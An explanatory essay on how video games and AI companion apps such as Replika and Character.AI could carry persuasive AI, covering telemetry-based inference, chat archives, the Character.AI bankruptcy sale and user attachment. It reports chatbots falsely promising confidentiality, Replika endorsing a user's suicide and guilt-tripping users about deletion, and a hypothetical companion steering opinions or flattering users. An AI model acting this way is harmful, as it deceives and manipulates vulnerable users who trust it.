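# Games and Companion Apps as Deployment Pathways for Persuasive AI

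## How games and companion apps could carry AI persuasion

Persuasive AI is AI that changes people's beliefs, attitudes or actions, whether or not anyone designed it to. It can reach people in everyday life through video games and AI companion apps. Both record in detail what their users do and hold their attention for hours, and many users grow fond of them. Some researchers argue that this combination could let a company, or somebody with access to its software, influence a great many people at once. The strength of that influence is disputed, and the researchers who raised the idea have doubts too.

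Karol, a hypothetical nineteen-year-old student, illustrates how the two products differ. Most evenings he plays a free puzzle game for forty minutes, then talks for half an hour to an AI character he has named Ada. The game's servers log when he opens it, which levels he fails, how long he waits before trying again, and the one time he paid for extra moves, after five losses in a row. The studio can infer that he is likely to spend money when he is frustrated, and the game can offer him a discount the next time he loses five in a row.

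The companion app stores what Karol has typed, including that he owes his brother money, may leave his course and probably won't bother to vote. The next evening Ada can ask, in a friendly tone, how the call with his brother went. If the company changed its instructions, Ada could use the same tone to give a view on whether he should leave the course or whom he should vote for.

### The terms

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as any case in which an AI system changes what its users believe. The definition leaves out the intent that "persuasion" usually implies, because a system may change beliefs without its designers wanting it to. In 2022, for example, Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. After long exchanges with the model, he became convinced that it was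 sentient, a belief Google had not intended to spread.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of two branches of persuasion. The other, rational persuasion, offers relevant facts and sound reasons. A fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise is using rational persuasion. If the coach also shames the client about their body, that part is manipulation. Both can occur in the same conversation, or even the same sentence, so they are harder to separate in a transcript than in theory.

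A dark pattern is a design that steers users towards what serves the company, against their own intention or interest, such as a subscription that takes one tap to start and six screens to cancel. Telemetry is the automatic, event-by-event record of what a player does in a game, such as the log of Karol's failed levels. A companion app, such as Replika, is a product built around a continuing personal relationship with an AI character. A deployment pathway is a product or channel through which an AI capability reaches people in ordinary life. Replika was one for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which its users could talk to every night without having heard of it.

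### How the two businesses earn their money

Replika, released in 2017, lets people build an AI friend or partner and chat with it at any hour. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, is a former journalist whose company's main product had been a chatbot that recommended restaurants. After her closest friend, Roman Mazurenko, died in a car accident in 2015, she collected his old messages from the people close to him and used them to make a chatbot that imitated him. Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore* describes that project as the origin of Replika.

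Replika offers friendship with its AI character for free. In March 2023 it charged $69.99 a year to make the character a romantic partner and to add extras such as voice calls, according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023). Mozilla's *Replika* (2024) describes much the same arrangement a year later. When a Startup Daily reviewer's character, Hope, seemed to be flirting, the reviewer asked about romantic feelings and was told that this kind of conversation required a yearly subscription of US$70.

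The reviewer took no offence and thought subscriptions were the best business model available, since companies tend to make money from non-paying users by selling advertisers access to them. That is a fair point, but this kind of subscription sells a closer bond, so the company still earns more when the bond deepens. The number of paying users has also grown. Kitco reported 250,000 among 2 million users, and fifteen months later Fortune (2024) reported 500,000 among 2 million.

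Free-to-play games cost nothing to download and play, and studios earn money from small purchases inside the game. According to the market-research firm Newzoo, these include costumes, power-ups, time-saving items and loot boxes, which are paid packs with random contents. Such purchases brought in $20.3 billion from PC games in 2025, nearly half of all PC game revenue, according to App2Top's report on Newzoo's data. Many free games also show advertisements, which Newzoo leaves out of its totals.

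Many players spend money on games over a year, but very few do on any given day. Newzoo's *Global Games Market Report 2025* (2025) puts the number of paying players at 1.6 billion, or 44% of all players, with average annual spending of $119.70 each. On Roblox, a platform of user-made games that is popular with children, only 1.25% of daily users paid on a given day in early 2025. Spending averaged $0.14 per daily user, or roughly $11 per person who paid that day. Newzoo considers the 1.25% and $0.14 figures normal for free mobile games. A business like this has to keep many people playing so that a few will buy, and it gains from estimating who will buy and when.

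### The argument in six premises

The case for seeing these products as a deployment pathway for persuasive AI runs as follows.

1. The platforms hold intimate data about their users, from telemetry and from what people tell a companion.
2. Users become attached, as their grief showed when Replika restricted erotic talk in 2023.
3. Companies tune the software to hold its users.
4. Data and attachment add to the persuasive power that AI already has.
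5. Some actor has both a motive to use that power and access to the platform.
6. The platforms reach so many people that a small effect on each adds up to a large one.

Each of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right. The one about persuasive power matters most, because if an affectionate, well-informed chatbot changes no more minds than a leaflet does, a companion app is just another place to advertise. The claim about reach is partly arithmetic. A message that persuades 1% of users would persuade 10,000 people on an app with a million users, but only if the 1% estimate is accurate and the app's users resemble the people in whom the effect was measured.

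### Time as the scarce ingredient

The argument draws heavily on Beth Barnes's GPT-3-era essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, which in turn draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. The essay begins with evidence that persuasion usually works poorly. Political canvassing in the United States has small effects, if any. About 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Where studies of propaganda and misinformation found measurable effects, the effects were typically shifts of one or two percentage points in vote share.

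Most of those studies, however, looked at very little exposure, such as a few minutes of television a week. Friends and partners probably shape people's views far more, although Barnes concedes that good data on this are hard to get. On this account, persuaders lack personalised interaction time, since no campaign can supply every voter with a friend. Software can provide that time in almost any quantity.

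Her "companion bot" scenario follows from this. A developer creates an AI persona for one particular person, who can talk to it as much as he likes. After some months, there is an even chance that he has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to continue, and that it affects his opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. However, someone else chooses the persona's opinions. The scenario requires only many evenings of conversation, not superhuman eloquence.

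Barnes also considers how a developer would train such a persona. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations, each ending with a question about what the person now thinks. But opinions stated right after a chat may not be sincere or lasting. Regular users of an AI persona would ease that problem, since the developer could track their opinions and behaviour for months. A companion app could therefore help improve persuasive AI as well as deliver it.

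Barnes's main counterpoint is that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate, because being easy to manipulate would have badly harmed our ancestors. This should hold at least when the contact is short, they do not trust the other party, and the action matters to them. Deliberate attempts at extreme manipulation fit this expectation. For example, MKUltra, the CIA's secret research programme on mind control, had little success, although Barnes doubts that its staff ran it well.

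This is a strong objection to the idea of a chatbot that converts strangers in ten minutes. It is much weaker against a companion, because a user who has confided in the same character for a year has had long contact with it and trusts it. Games include both kinds of contact. People can be expected to ignore a pop-up offer in a puzzle game, but a character who has accompanied a player through two hundred hours of story is closer to Ada.

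Barnes presented the danger cautiously. She gave the companion bot a 30% chance of becoming technically possible early enough to matter, meaning at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. She gave a 15% chance to an AI that half of a forewarned audience would come to trust above other sources. She called these numbers "very made-up". She also guessed that the persuasion problem was about a tenth the size of the more familiar problem of AI systems seeking power for themselves, and noted that earlier alarms about social media and polarisation had probably been wrong.

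Part of her essay suggests that AI could influence people's beliefs without anyone intending to persuade them. A company that trains its model on naive customer feedback will tend to get a system that tells people what they want to hear and confirms what they already believe. The result would differ from that of a propaganda campaign, because flattery pushes each user further in the direction they already lean, whereas a party or a government wants everyone to move the same way.

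### Persuasion inside a relationship

Burtell and Woodside look more closely at the relationship itself, using a list of factors in persuasion from the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues. The list includes trust in the communicator, the emotional pull of the message, the predispositions of the audience and how long the effect lasts. A companion app can make some use of every factor on the list. Attachment can raise trust, private disclosures reveal predispositions, and regular conversations give the app another chance to persuade when an effect fades.

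Their evidence that such bonds form comes from products already on sale. In a study by Skjuve and colleagues, Replika users began sharing intimate details of their lives fairly quickly, and one described the chatbot as a "wife kind of thing". Xiaoice, a Chinese companion that Microsoft created in 2014, was explicitly designed to increase the number of conversational turns per session. An in-house study counted 23 turns in a typical session, compared with nine in text-message conversations between people. These figures come from the developer, and they measure engagement rather than whether anyone changed their mind.

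Burtell and Woodside rely on imagined cases to show how a user's bond with a virtual partner could lead to influence. In one, a user tells the partner that he is hungry, and it suggests a restaurant that has paid for the mention. In another, the partner asks a user what she thought of a televised debate, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate's competence. A virtual partner can fit its message to each user, whereas a celebrity endorsement is the same for everyone. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a system can adjust its approach to each reply and proceed in steps too small to notice, and that most conversations go without human review because there are so many of them.

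In 2023, Burtell and Woodside called Replika basic because it had no long-term memory. Dmytro Klochko, who has led the company since 2025, now promises an AI that follows up on earlier conversations, knows the people in a user's life and prompts the user to contact them. He says he wants to help people flourish offline, perhaps by getting them to text a long-lost friend. If this works, it will still be persuasion, though of a kind many users would welcome, and it would show that the app can get people to act.

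### How many people use them

The best recent figure for young people comes from a November 2026 Gallup study, which surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). It found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. The 33% covers any AI used as a companion, so it would include a teenager who confides in a general-purpose chatbot but has never opened a companion app.

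Having an AI companion does not imply devotion to it, since young people in most countries were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Nearly half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey cannot show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% make significant emotional or social use of AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

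User counts for single apps are less reliable. MindSite News' *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026) repeats the company's figure of over 30 million Replika users, while Platformer reports that the app claims more than 40 million. Kuyda cited 30 million in August 2024, two months after Fortune reported 2 million, so these figures cannot all measure the same thing. The larger figures probably include every account ever opened.

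Games reach far more people. GamesBeat's *Global players could reach 4 billion by 2029* reports that Newzoo forecasts 3.70 billion players for 2026, including 3.10 billion on mobile devices. The total is 62% of everyone online, and Newzoo expects the industry's growth to depend increasingly on keeping and charging existing players. But the total includes anyone who has played at least once in the past six months, even someone who opened a card game twice, with no attachment to the game and no conversation in it. Far fewer people have the long, trusted contact in Barnes's scenario, so multiplying an effect found in devoted companion users by 3.7 billion would not give a meaningful estimate.

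## What games and companion apps record about their users

Almost all modern games send data about their players' behaviour over the internet, according to *Recommendations and best practices for data protection in video games* (2026) by Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD. Even someone who opens a card game only twice leaves a record on a server. Companion apps keep whatever their users type. These records seem at first to support the argument's first premise, that these platforms hold intimate data.

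But a large amount of data can contain little intimate information. Karol's puzzle game holds thousands of facts about him, nearly all about puzzles. To learn anything that would help somebody influence him, the studio has to use behavioural inference, which means estimating a person's unstated traits, moods or circumstances from what they do. The companion app can often skip this step because Karol tells Ada about his debts himself.

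### From an event log to a guess

Suppose Karol opens the puzzle game at ten past nine and gets stuck on level 212. The developer has already chosen which events to log. The AEPD's examples of loggable events include starting a level and visiting the shop. Most games log events with a software kit from an analytics company, which groups Karol's events into small packets and sends them to outside servers for later analysis.

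Other kinds of game log much more. In an online multiplayer game, the company's server receives every player's position and interactions, so its log often contains more than one made on the player's device. Racing games can stream a car's speed and position continuously. The AEPD says dozens of signals per second are usual. Developers can also start logging new events remotely, or log one group of players in more depth, without issuing a full update. This helps them test changes to the game or its prices on some players before others.

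A list of timestamps is of little use by itself, so analysts turn it into features, numbers that summarise many events. A model then uses the features to guess something about the player. For Karol, the steps might look like this.

| What the server records | What an analyst calculates | What a model might guess |
|---|---|---|
| Five failed attempts at level 212, with times | Average wait before trying again | He is persistent, or easily frustrated |
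| A shop visit after the fifth loss, then a purchase | Number of losses before he pays | He spends on impulse |
| Logins after midnight on weekdays | Share of play that happens late at night | He is a student, works shifts or sleeps badly |
| Four days without a login | Change in the gap between sessions | He is about to give up the game |

Any of the guesses in the right-hand column could be wrong. The five failures could come from a stubborn player or an exasperated one, and the midnight sessions may have been played by a flatmate who borrowed the phone. The AEPD also lists technical causes of error, including lag, lost connections and software bugs.

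To learn to predict a trait from features, a model needs examples where the trait is already known. Academic researchers usually get them by asking players to fill in a personality questionnaire. A studio can more easily use its own logs, which record which past players paid and which left. It can train a model on these to predict purchases directly, without inferring anyone's personality. According to the AEPD, companies use such inferences to find "whales", players who spend unusually large sums, and to predict "churn", players quitting the game. Companies can also use them to adjust a level's difficulty or catch cheats, which most players would probably welcome.

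### The catalogue of possible inferences

Kröger, Raschke and colleagues (2023), in *Surveilling the gamers*, classified the data that games collect and what a company might infer from it. Their categories of inference are biometric identity, age and gender, emotions, skills, interests, consumption habits and personality traits. The AEPD's list includes many of the same traits in finer detail, such as reflexes, memory and teamwork under skills, and stress and disappointment under emotions. It also includes frugality or wastefulness, physical and mental health, drug use and "overall psychological maturity".

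Some of the data that games can record comes from sensors that most players do not own. Virtual-reality headsets can capture posture and eye movements, and some can capture heart rate. A few companies sell gaming headsets that measure electrical activity in the brain, with software designed to detect focus or fatigue and adjust the game in response. Microphones are far more common. Verma, Dal Pont and Nielsen note that Microsoft, which makes the Xbox, tells customers that the voice clips it collects may include background sounds.

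Both catalogues are useful for seeing what a company could attempt, but listing an inference does not show how often it is right, and the AEPD gives no error rates. The AEPD also lists swaying political opinions as a possible result of detailed profiling, but gives no evidence that any game company has done it. Inferring "psychological maturity" is especially doubtful, because it is hard to say what a correct answer would be.

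The AEPD's claim that players seldom know what a game collects is better supported. People who type their name into a form know that they have disclosed it and can give a false one, but they can do little to disguise how long they hesitate before a purchase. Privacy policies offer limited help because they use phrases such as "improving user experience" to describe behavioural profiling. A study from Aalto University in Finland found that the privacy policies and practices of online games contained designs that could deceive or coerce players, according to the university's *Online games use dark designs to collect player data*.

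### How accurate are the guesses?

Most research on personality and play uses the Big five, a standard set of traits comprising openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Personality and Behavior in Role-based Online Games* (2019) compared these traits with the characters people chose in an online game and how they behaved in matches. Across all 811 samples, the correlations were weak. The paper suggests that noisy data or the many players with near-neutral scores may explain this. Excluding neutral players might well produce stronger correlations, but a studio could not exclude them, because it does not know in advance who they are and, on most traits, a large share of people score near the middle.

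*Modeling Player Personality Factors from In-Game Behavior and Affective Expression* (2023) describes an attempt to infer players' traits from game logs. People played an open-world role-playing game and filled in several questionnaires, including ones on aggression and resilience. The researchers totaled each player's actions over time and used a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the questionnaire scores. The study was exploratory, meant to find out whether the approach could work and which actions were most informative.

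Stronger results tend to come from smaller studies. *MentalGame* (2026), a paper about using games to match software developers to jobs, lists several. One measured 275 variables while 44 people played a game and found a strong correlation between the game-based results and a personality questionnaire. Another tested a game on 30 people without telling them it was a personality assessment.

The study of 44 people tested 275 variables against each trait, so some would correlate with it by chance. In a sample that small, a variable unrelated to a trait will still show a correlation of about 0.3 or more, positive or negative, roughly one time in twenty. That gives around 14 such correlations per trait. The finding could still be real, but it would need to hold up in a new group of players before studios, or people worried about studios, should rely on it.

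*Open Play* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger sample, with telemetry from about 2,000 people who play on Nintendo Switch, Steam and Xbox, along with measures of their mental health, motivations, well-being and cognitive ability. Researchers can use it to check some of the claims in the catalogues against data from ordinary players.

Identifying players from their data is much easier than inferring their personalities. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Nair and colleagues (2023) studied people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music. They trained a model on five minutes of movement from each of 55,541 players. The model then identified the right player out of the whole pool 94% of the time when given another 100 seconds of movement, and 73% of the time when given ten seconds.

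Matching players to earlier recordings was easier because everyone played the same game, which makes their movements easy to compare. A match also does not reveal a player's name unless somebody has stored it with the recording. Even so, a player who takes a new username might still be linked to their earlier play. The AEPD warns of the same risk in more ordinary games, where a reused nickname or a distinctive way of playing can connect accounts, and where companies may combine the result with records from data brokers.

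### What a weak correlation buys

Since most of the evidence on personality points to weak correlations, it helps to know what one is worth. Suppose that the speed at which players retry a failed level correlates with impulsiveness at r = 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This is a hypothetical figure, and a generous one for a single measure taken from a game. If both quantities follow a normal distribution together, the chance that the measure puts a player on the correct side of the median is

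1/2 + arcsin(r)/π = 0.5 + 0.097, or about 60%.

The formula can be derived geometrically. Impulsiveness can be written as r times the measure plus unrelated noise, all suitably scaled. Plotting every player with the measure on one axis and the noise on the other gives a round cloud. One line through the centre separates players above and below the median on the measure, and another does the same for impulsiveness. The misjudged players lie in two opposite wedges between the lines. Each wedge has an angle of arccos(r), which is about 72.5 degrees when r is 0.3, so the two together take up 145 of the circle's 360 degrees and contain 40% of the players.

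The studio's measure of impulsiveness is right 60% of the time, ten percentage points better than chance, which makes it nearly useless for judging Karol. The AEPD raises the possibility that companies could calculate a "financial risk factor" from someone's play and pass it to a lender or an employer. A lender who turned away everyone this measure classed as impulsive would be wrong about two in five of them. The measure would need a correlation of about 0.95 to be right 90% of the time, and no personality study of players has found one close to that.

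By contrast, a studio deciding which players to show a discount can tolerate many errors. Suppose it has a million players and sends the offer to the 100,000 with the highest impulsivity scores. About 22,000 of them will be among the most impulsive tenth, compared with 10,000 if the studio had picked at random. Misjudging the other 78,000 does the studio almost no harm, because a player who does not want extra moves can close the window.

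Poor guesses can be valuable at scale for this reason, but a studio that measures impulsiveness wants to predict purchases, and the extra step makes its guesses worse. If the measure correlates with impulsiveness at 0.3, impulsiveness correlates with buying at 0.3, and the measure is related to buying in no other way, then the measure correlates with buying at only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The chance of correctly guessing whether someone buys more or less than the median falls to about 53%. Studios therefore have a good reason to predict purchases directly from past purchases. A campaigner who used puzzle scores to guess which political message would move a particular player would lose accuracy at each step in the same way.

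Combining measures makes predictions of a trait more accurate. If four measures each correlate with a trait at 0.3 and don't correlate with one another, their combined correlation with the trait is 0.6, which is enough to put people on the correct side of the median about 70% of the time. But measures from a single game usually do correlate with one another. Someone who retries quickly probably also taps through the shop quickly, so the second measure adds less than the first. Data from other games, or from outside games, would add more.

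### Why conversation gives away more

The puzzle game might put Karol in a group of players who are more likely than average to be short of cash, but no pattern of failed levels would reveal that he owes his brother money. Ada has a record of the debt and of why Karol hasn't called his brother. If he tells Ada that he probably won't vote, this doesn't have to be inferred from a correlation.

A chat log also records how someone feels about a fact, and usually what they have tried to do about it. A persuader would want to know this, and telemetry rarely contains it. A language model can summarise months of messages, so the size of the archive no longer protects anyone. The log may also describe people who never signed up or agreed to a privacy policy, such as Karol's brother.

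Companion apps can accumulate long records of their users' conversations. Character.AI, an app on which people talk to fictional or imagined characters, keeps all of its users' chats, which continue over weeks or even months, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Users typically spend two hours a day on the platform, according to a court filing reported in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

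The archive includes sexually explicit conversations with both adults and children, as well as chats about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Many users confided in characters presented as therapists or physicians. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and often gives a rough location. The archive also holds risk scores for users the company had flagged, so it includes inferences about users as well as their chats.

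Removing names would not make such a collection anonymous. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that people underestimate how easily months of detailed chats can identify them. Anyone who knew Karol could identify him from his course, his brother and the size of his debt.

A company can learn only so much from these messages, because it can't take them all literally. On a role-playing app, a user who writes that he has killed a man is most likely playing a detective story, and one who writes that she is desperate may be speaking for a character. People also exaggerate and lie. Even so, months of context usually let a company distinguish role-play from a user's real life, and a real disclosure is far more specific than anything a game studio could infer from play.

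Games and companion apps are also becoming harder to tell apart. The AEPD lists AI-driven characters among the ways a game can gather data about its players. A player might tell an innkeeper in a fantasy game about a bad day at work, and the studio would then have the player's own account of something it could previously only guess.

### Chats and advertising

Some large companies have begun using AI conversations to choose which advertisements people see. Meta announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to help select the posts and advertisements it shows them. Someone who chatted about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would exclude conversations about certain sensitive topics, including religion, health, sexual orientation and politics. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT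 for American users of its free and lowest-priced plans. It said it would match the advertisements to the user's current conversation, and promised to keep conversations private from advertisers.

That promise only protects users from advertisers reading their chats. It does less to limit influence, since the platform can match an ad to a person at a well-chosen moment without telling the advertiser anything about them. A list of excluded topics is a more direct protection, provided that the company's software can recognise them. For instance, it is not obvious whether a conversation about sleeping badly since a break-up counts as one about health.

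Neither assistant is strictly a companion app, although many people confide in general-purpose assistants too. The companion apps have relied more on subscriptions, which gives their makers less reason to sell access to what the apps record about users. But a subscription business can fail, and its creditors would then like to make money from its archive.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million, blamed high development costs, and planned an auction starting with a $20 million bid from Disney. Smalley reports that lawsuits had hastened its decline. At least seven families had sued over suicides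 or mental harm they attribute to its chatbots.

The assets on offer included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The platform had only about 12 million monthly active users worldwide, so a large share of the American accounts must have been idle, and their owners may have forgotten that the conversations still existed.

Many users had some reason to think that nobody would ever sell their conversations. On 27 October the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, told the court that when users asked a Character.AI chatbot whether their conversations were private, it said they were and called itself "a safe, confidential space to share openly". Two consumer groups got a similar answer from a chatbot posing as a therapist, which promised that anything they shared would stay between them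 and the chatbot (Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

Company policy was different. The US Trustee called the privacy policy "ambiguous", but it allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business changed hands. The company had revised the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. Presumably no one at Character.AI wrote the chatbots' promises. A language model playing a therapist tends to produce what a therapist would say, and real therapists promise confidentiality. But the promises could affect a trusting user in the same way as a deliberate lie. That would be persuasive AI in the broad sense, since users would come to hold a false belief that encourages them to disclose more, even though nobody set out to spread it. Nobody has counted how many users asked the question or believed the answer.

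By 15 October, 40 state attorneys general had asked the court to protect children and other users in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). They set nine conditions for the handling of user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the 48-page form of sale contract the company published included none of them.

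The states and the US Trustee had more success when they asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect the people in the records. The court ordered the appointment, and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, an announcement by Oregon's Department of Justice on 18 November (Nguyen, 2026). Thompson can recommend conditions for the sale, but the judge makes the final decision.

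On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to make the opening bid for the platform. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) shows from Delaware's company register that the firm had existed for one day. It offered $10 million in cash and would take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. Five days later, Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) has since identified the owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by the New York firm Octave Advisors.

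Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia filed an objection on 23 November. They argued that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. The buyer could also pass the chats to a related company, or sell them, without telling users or the court. They asked the judge to reject the terms, or at least to keep children's conversations and other sensitive information out of any deal. Saubestre had said in October, before this bid existed, that a buyer would be bound by the old policy unless users agreed to a change. The states read the bid's terms as removing that protection.

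Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform with a bid worth over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney made a separate $20 million deal that included a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

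In the same announcement, the company answered its critics by denying that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs would continue running Character.AI, and that user information had to move with the platform so people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said that accounts of users under 18 and their associated data would not transfer, and that the buyer was committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards.

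Much of this is reasonable. If a sale wiped every history, many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for a year. Excluding minors' accounts also at least partly meets one of the states' main demands. The price doesn't suggest that bidders considered the archive very valuable. The cash comes to a little over a dollar per American account and also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models, although the threat of further lawsuits probably lowered the price.

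The exclusion still leaves gaps. It covers the accounts of people who are under 18, but the states had objected to the sale of any chats that users wrote as minors. As the announcement is worded, the buyer could receive messages that someone of Karol's age wrote three years ago. The exclusion may also miss children who gave a false age at sign-up. Jones adds that the company may have built its AI models on data it had no legal right to collect. If that data included children's chats, excluding their accounts from the sale would not remove the chats from the models.

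The company's main point also settles little about influence. A data broker who bought the archive would have many secrets but no good way to use them on the people who told them, beyond targeted advertising or blackmail. A firm that runs the platform also controls the characters to whom people told those secrets. Nothing suggests that Smirks and Pangs plans to misuse either the secrets or the characters. But the sale, for less than the price of many office buildings, shows that both can pass together to a new owner whom the users did not choose.

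As of 6 December the court had not approved the deal. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete the sale around the end of the month. The closest precedent points towards approval with conditions. In 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri allowed the genetic-testing company 23andMe to sell its business, including its customers' data, after a two-day hearing and a report from a privacy ombudsman. Some states had negotiated terms with the company and the buyer beforehand, and the judge approved the sale over the objections of others.

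## How people become attached to AI companions

Character.AI defended the sale of its platform partly by saying that users would want to keep their characters. The argument's second premise is the stronger claim that people form real attachments to such characters, which could give whoever runs the software some power over them. Many users say they love a companion, but people say the same of a car or a brand of biscuit, so it matters what kind of bond they mean.

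### What counts as attachment

In psychology, attachment means something narrower than fondness. John Bowlby used the idea to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers, and later researchers extended it to adult relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists four signs of attachment: people try to stay close to the other party, are distressed by losing it, turn to it for comfort when something goes wrong (a "safe haven"), and get the confidence to go off and do other things from its support (a "secure base").

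Suppose Karol argues with his brother. If he opens the companion app before he speaks to anybody else, Ada, his AI companion, is a safe haven. If he then rings his brother because he knows he can talk to Ada afterwards, she is also a secure base. If the app goes down for a weekend and he is only bored, he shows little separation distress, however many hours he usually spends on it.

His puzzle game is more likely a habit. He opens it at about the same time each evening, and another game would probably do just as well. Enjoyment differs from both habit and attachment. It is how pleasant something is while it lasts, and a bond can outlast the pleasure. People also grow fond of characters in novels and television series, sometimes enough to grieve when a series ends. But those characters cannot answer, ask how the day went or complain of neglect. A companion can do all three, so the affection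 at least appears mutual.

Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, propose a stricter test for attachment, which requires evidence that a person seeks out this particular partner under stress and ventures out more confidently because of it. Liking, trust and hours of use don't count. Exposure is a poor guide to a bond, since older research on infants found that the adult a baby preferred was not always the one who did most of the routine care. Khan and Blagrove agree with an earlier review that no relationship between a person and a robot yet qualifies as an attachment.

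De Freitas believes that AI companions show all four signs, though he calls the evidence for the secure base the most tentative. Most of the research relies on questionnaires and forum posts, which would not satisfy Khan and Blagrove. But a looser standard may be enough for studying influence. Someone who seeks a character's company, relies on it and would be upset to lose it has given the character's owner some leverage, whether or not a developmental psychologist would call the bond attachment.

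### How Replika's users describe the bond

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 101 Replika users to rate their relationships with various people, brands and apps. The users rated Replika above a close friend and below only a close family member for closeness, support and satisfaction.

The researchers then asked 120 users to imagine that something they valued had ceased to exist. Users rated how much they would mourn it on a scale from 0 to 100, giving 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet, about 55 for a favourite game character and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to be no more disappointed by losing their Replika than by losing a favourite app. This is good evidence that users feel something other than annoyance at losing a useful product.

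Both groups came from online communities of Replika enthusiasts, and the people in the first study felt about as close to their colleagues as to the apps they used, so they were hardly typical. Predicted grief may also differ from real grief. The score for game characters was only nine points lower, even among people devoted enough to Replika to join a forum about it.

*Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health from Replika's Reddit community, written between 2017 and 2021. Lonely users mostly said they had been lonely before they found the app. One described role-playing a hike and a dinner with Replika and feeling valued in an otherwise miserable life. This fits the idea of a safe haven, as do the posts from people who turned to Replika when they were suicidal.

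Many users also felt that they had to look after Replika. It told them that it was lonely and had missed them, and one user felt guilty imagining their Replika sitting by her phone, waiting. Another told their Replika that they were going to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt. Laestadius and colleagues call this role-taking and argue that it sets dependence on Replika apart from dependence on other technology, such as social media, which users do not usually feel they have to look after.

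Knowing that Replika was software did not necessarily weaken a user's bond with it. One user wrote that their Replika wasn't real, but also that the two of them really loved each other. Users' reliance on the app also made its failures more dangerous. When one user asked whether it would be a good thing if they killed themselves, Replika replied that it would.

Negative experiences appeared in 218 of the posts and positive ones in 144. These counts do not measure how often Replika harms people, because the researchers searched for words such as "depression", "lonely" and "suicide", and people in distress may be more likely to post. The posts do show that some users kept returning to a companion that upset them, partly for the companion's sake.

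### The change of February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for all users without warning. Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Companions that used to flirt back now answered flirtatious messages with "let's change the subject".

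De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February of that year. Daily posts rose from 93 before the change to 374 after it, and negative posts from 23 to 141. Posts containing phrases linked to mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63. Moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services.

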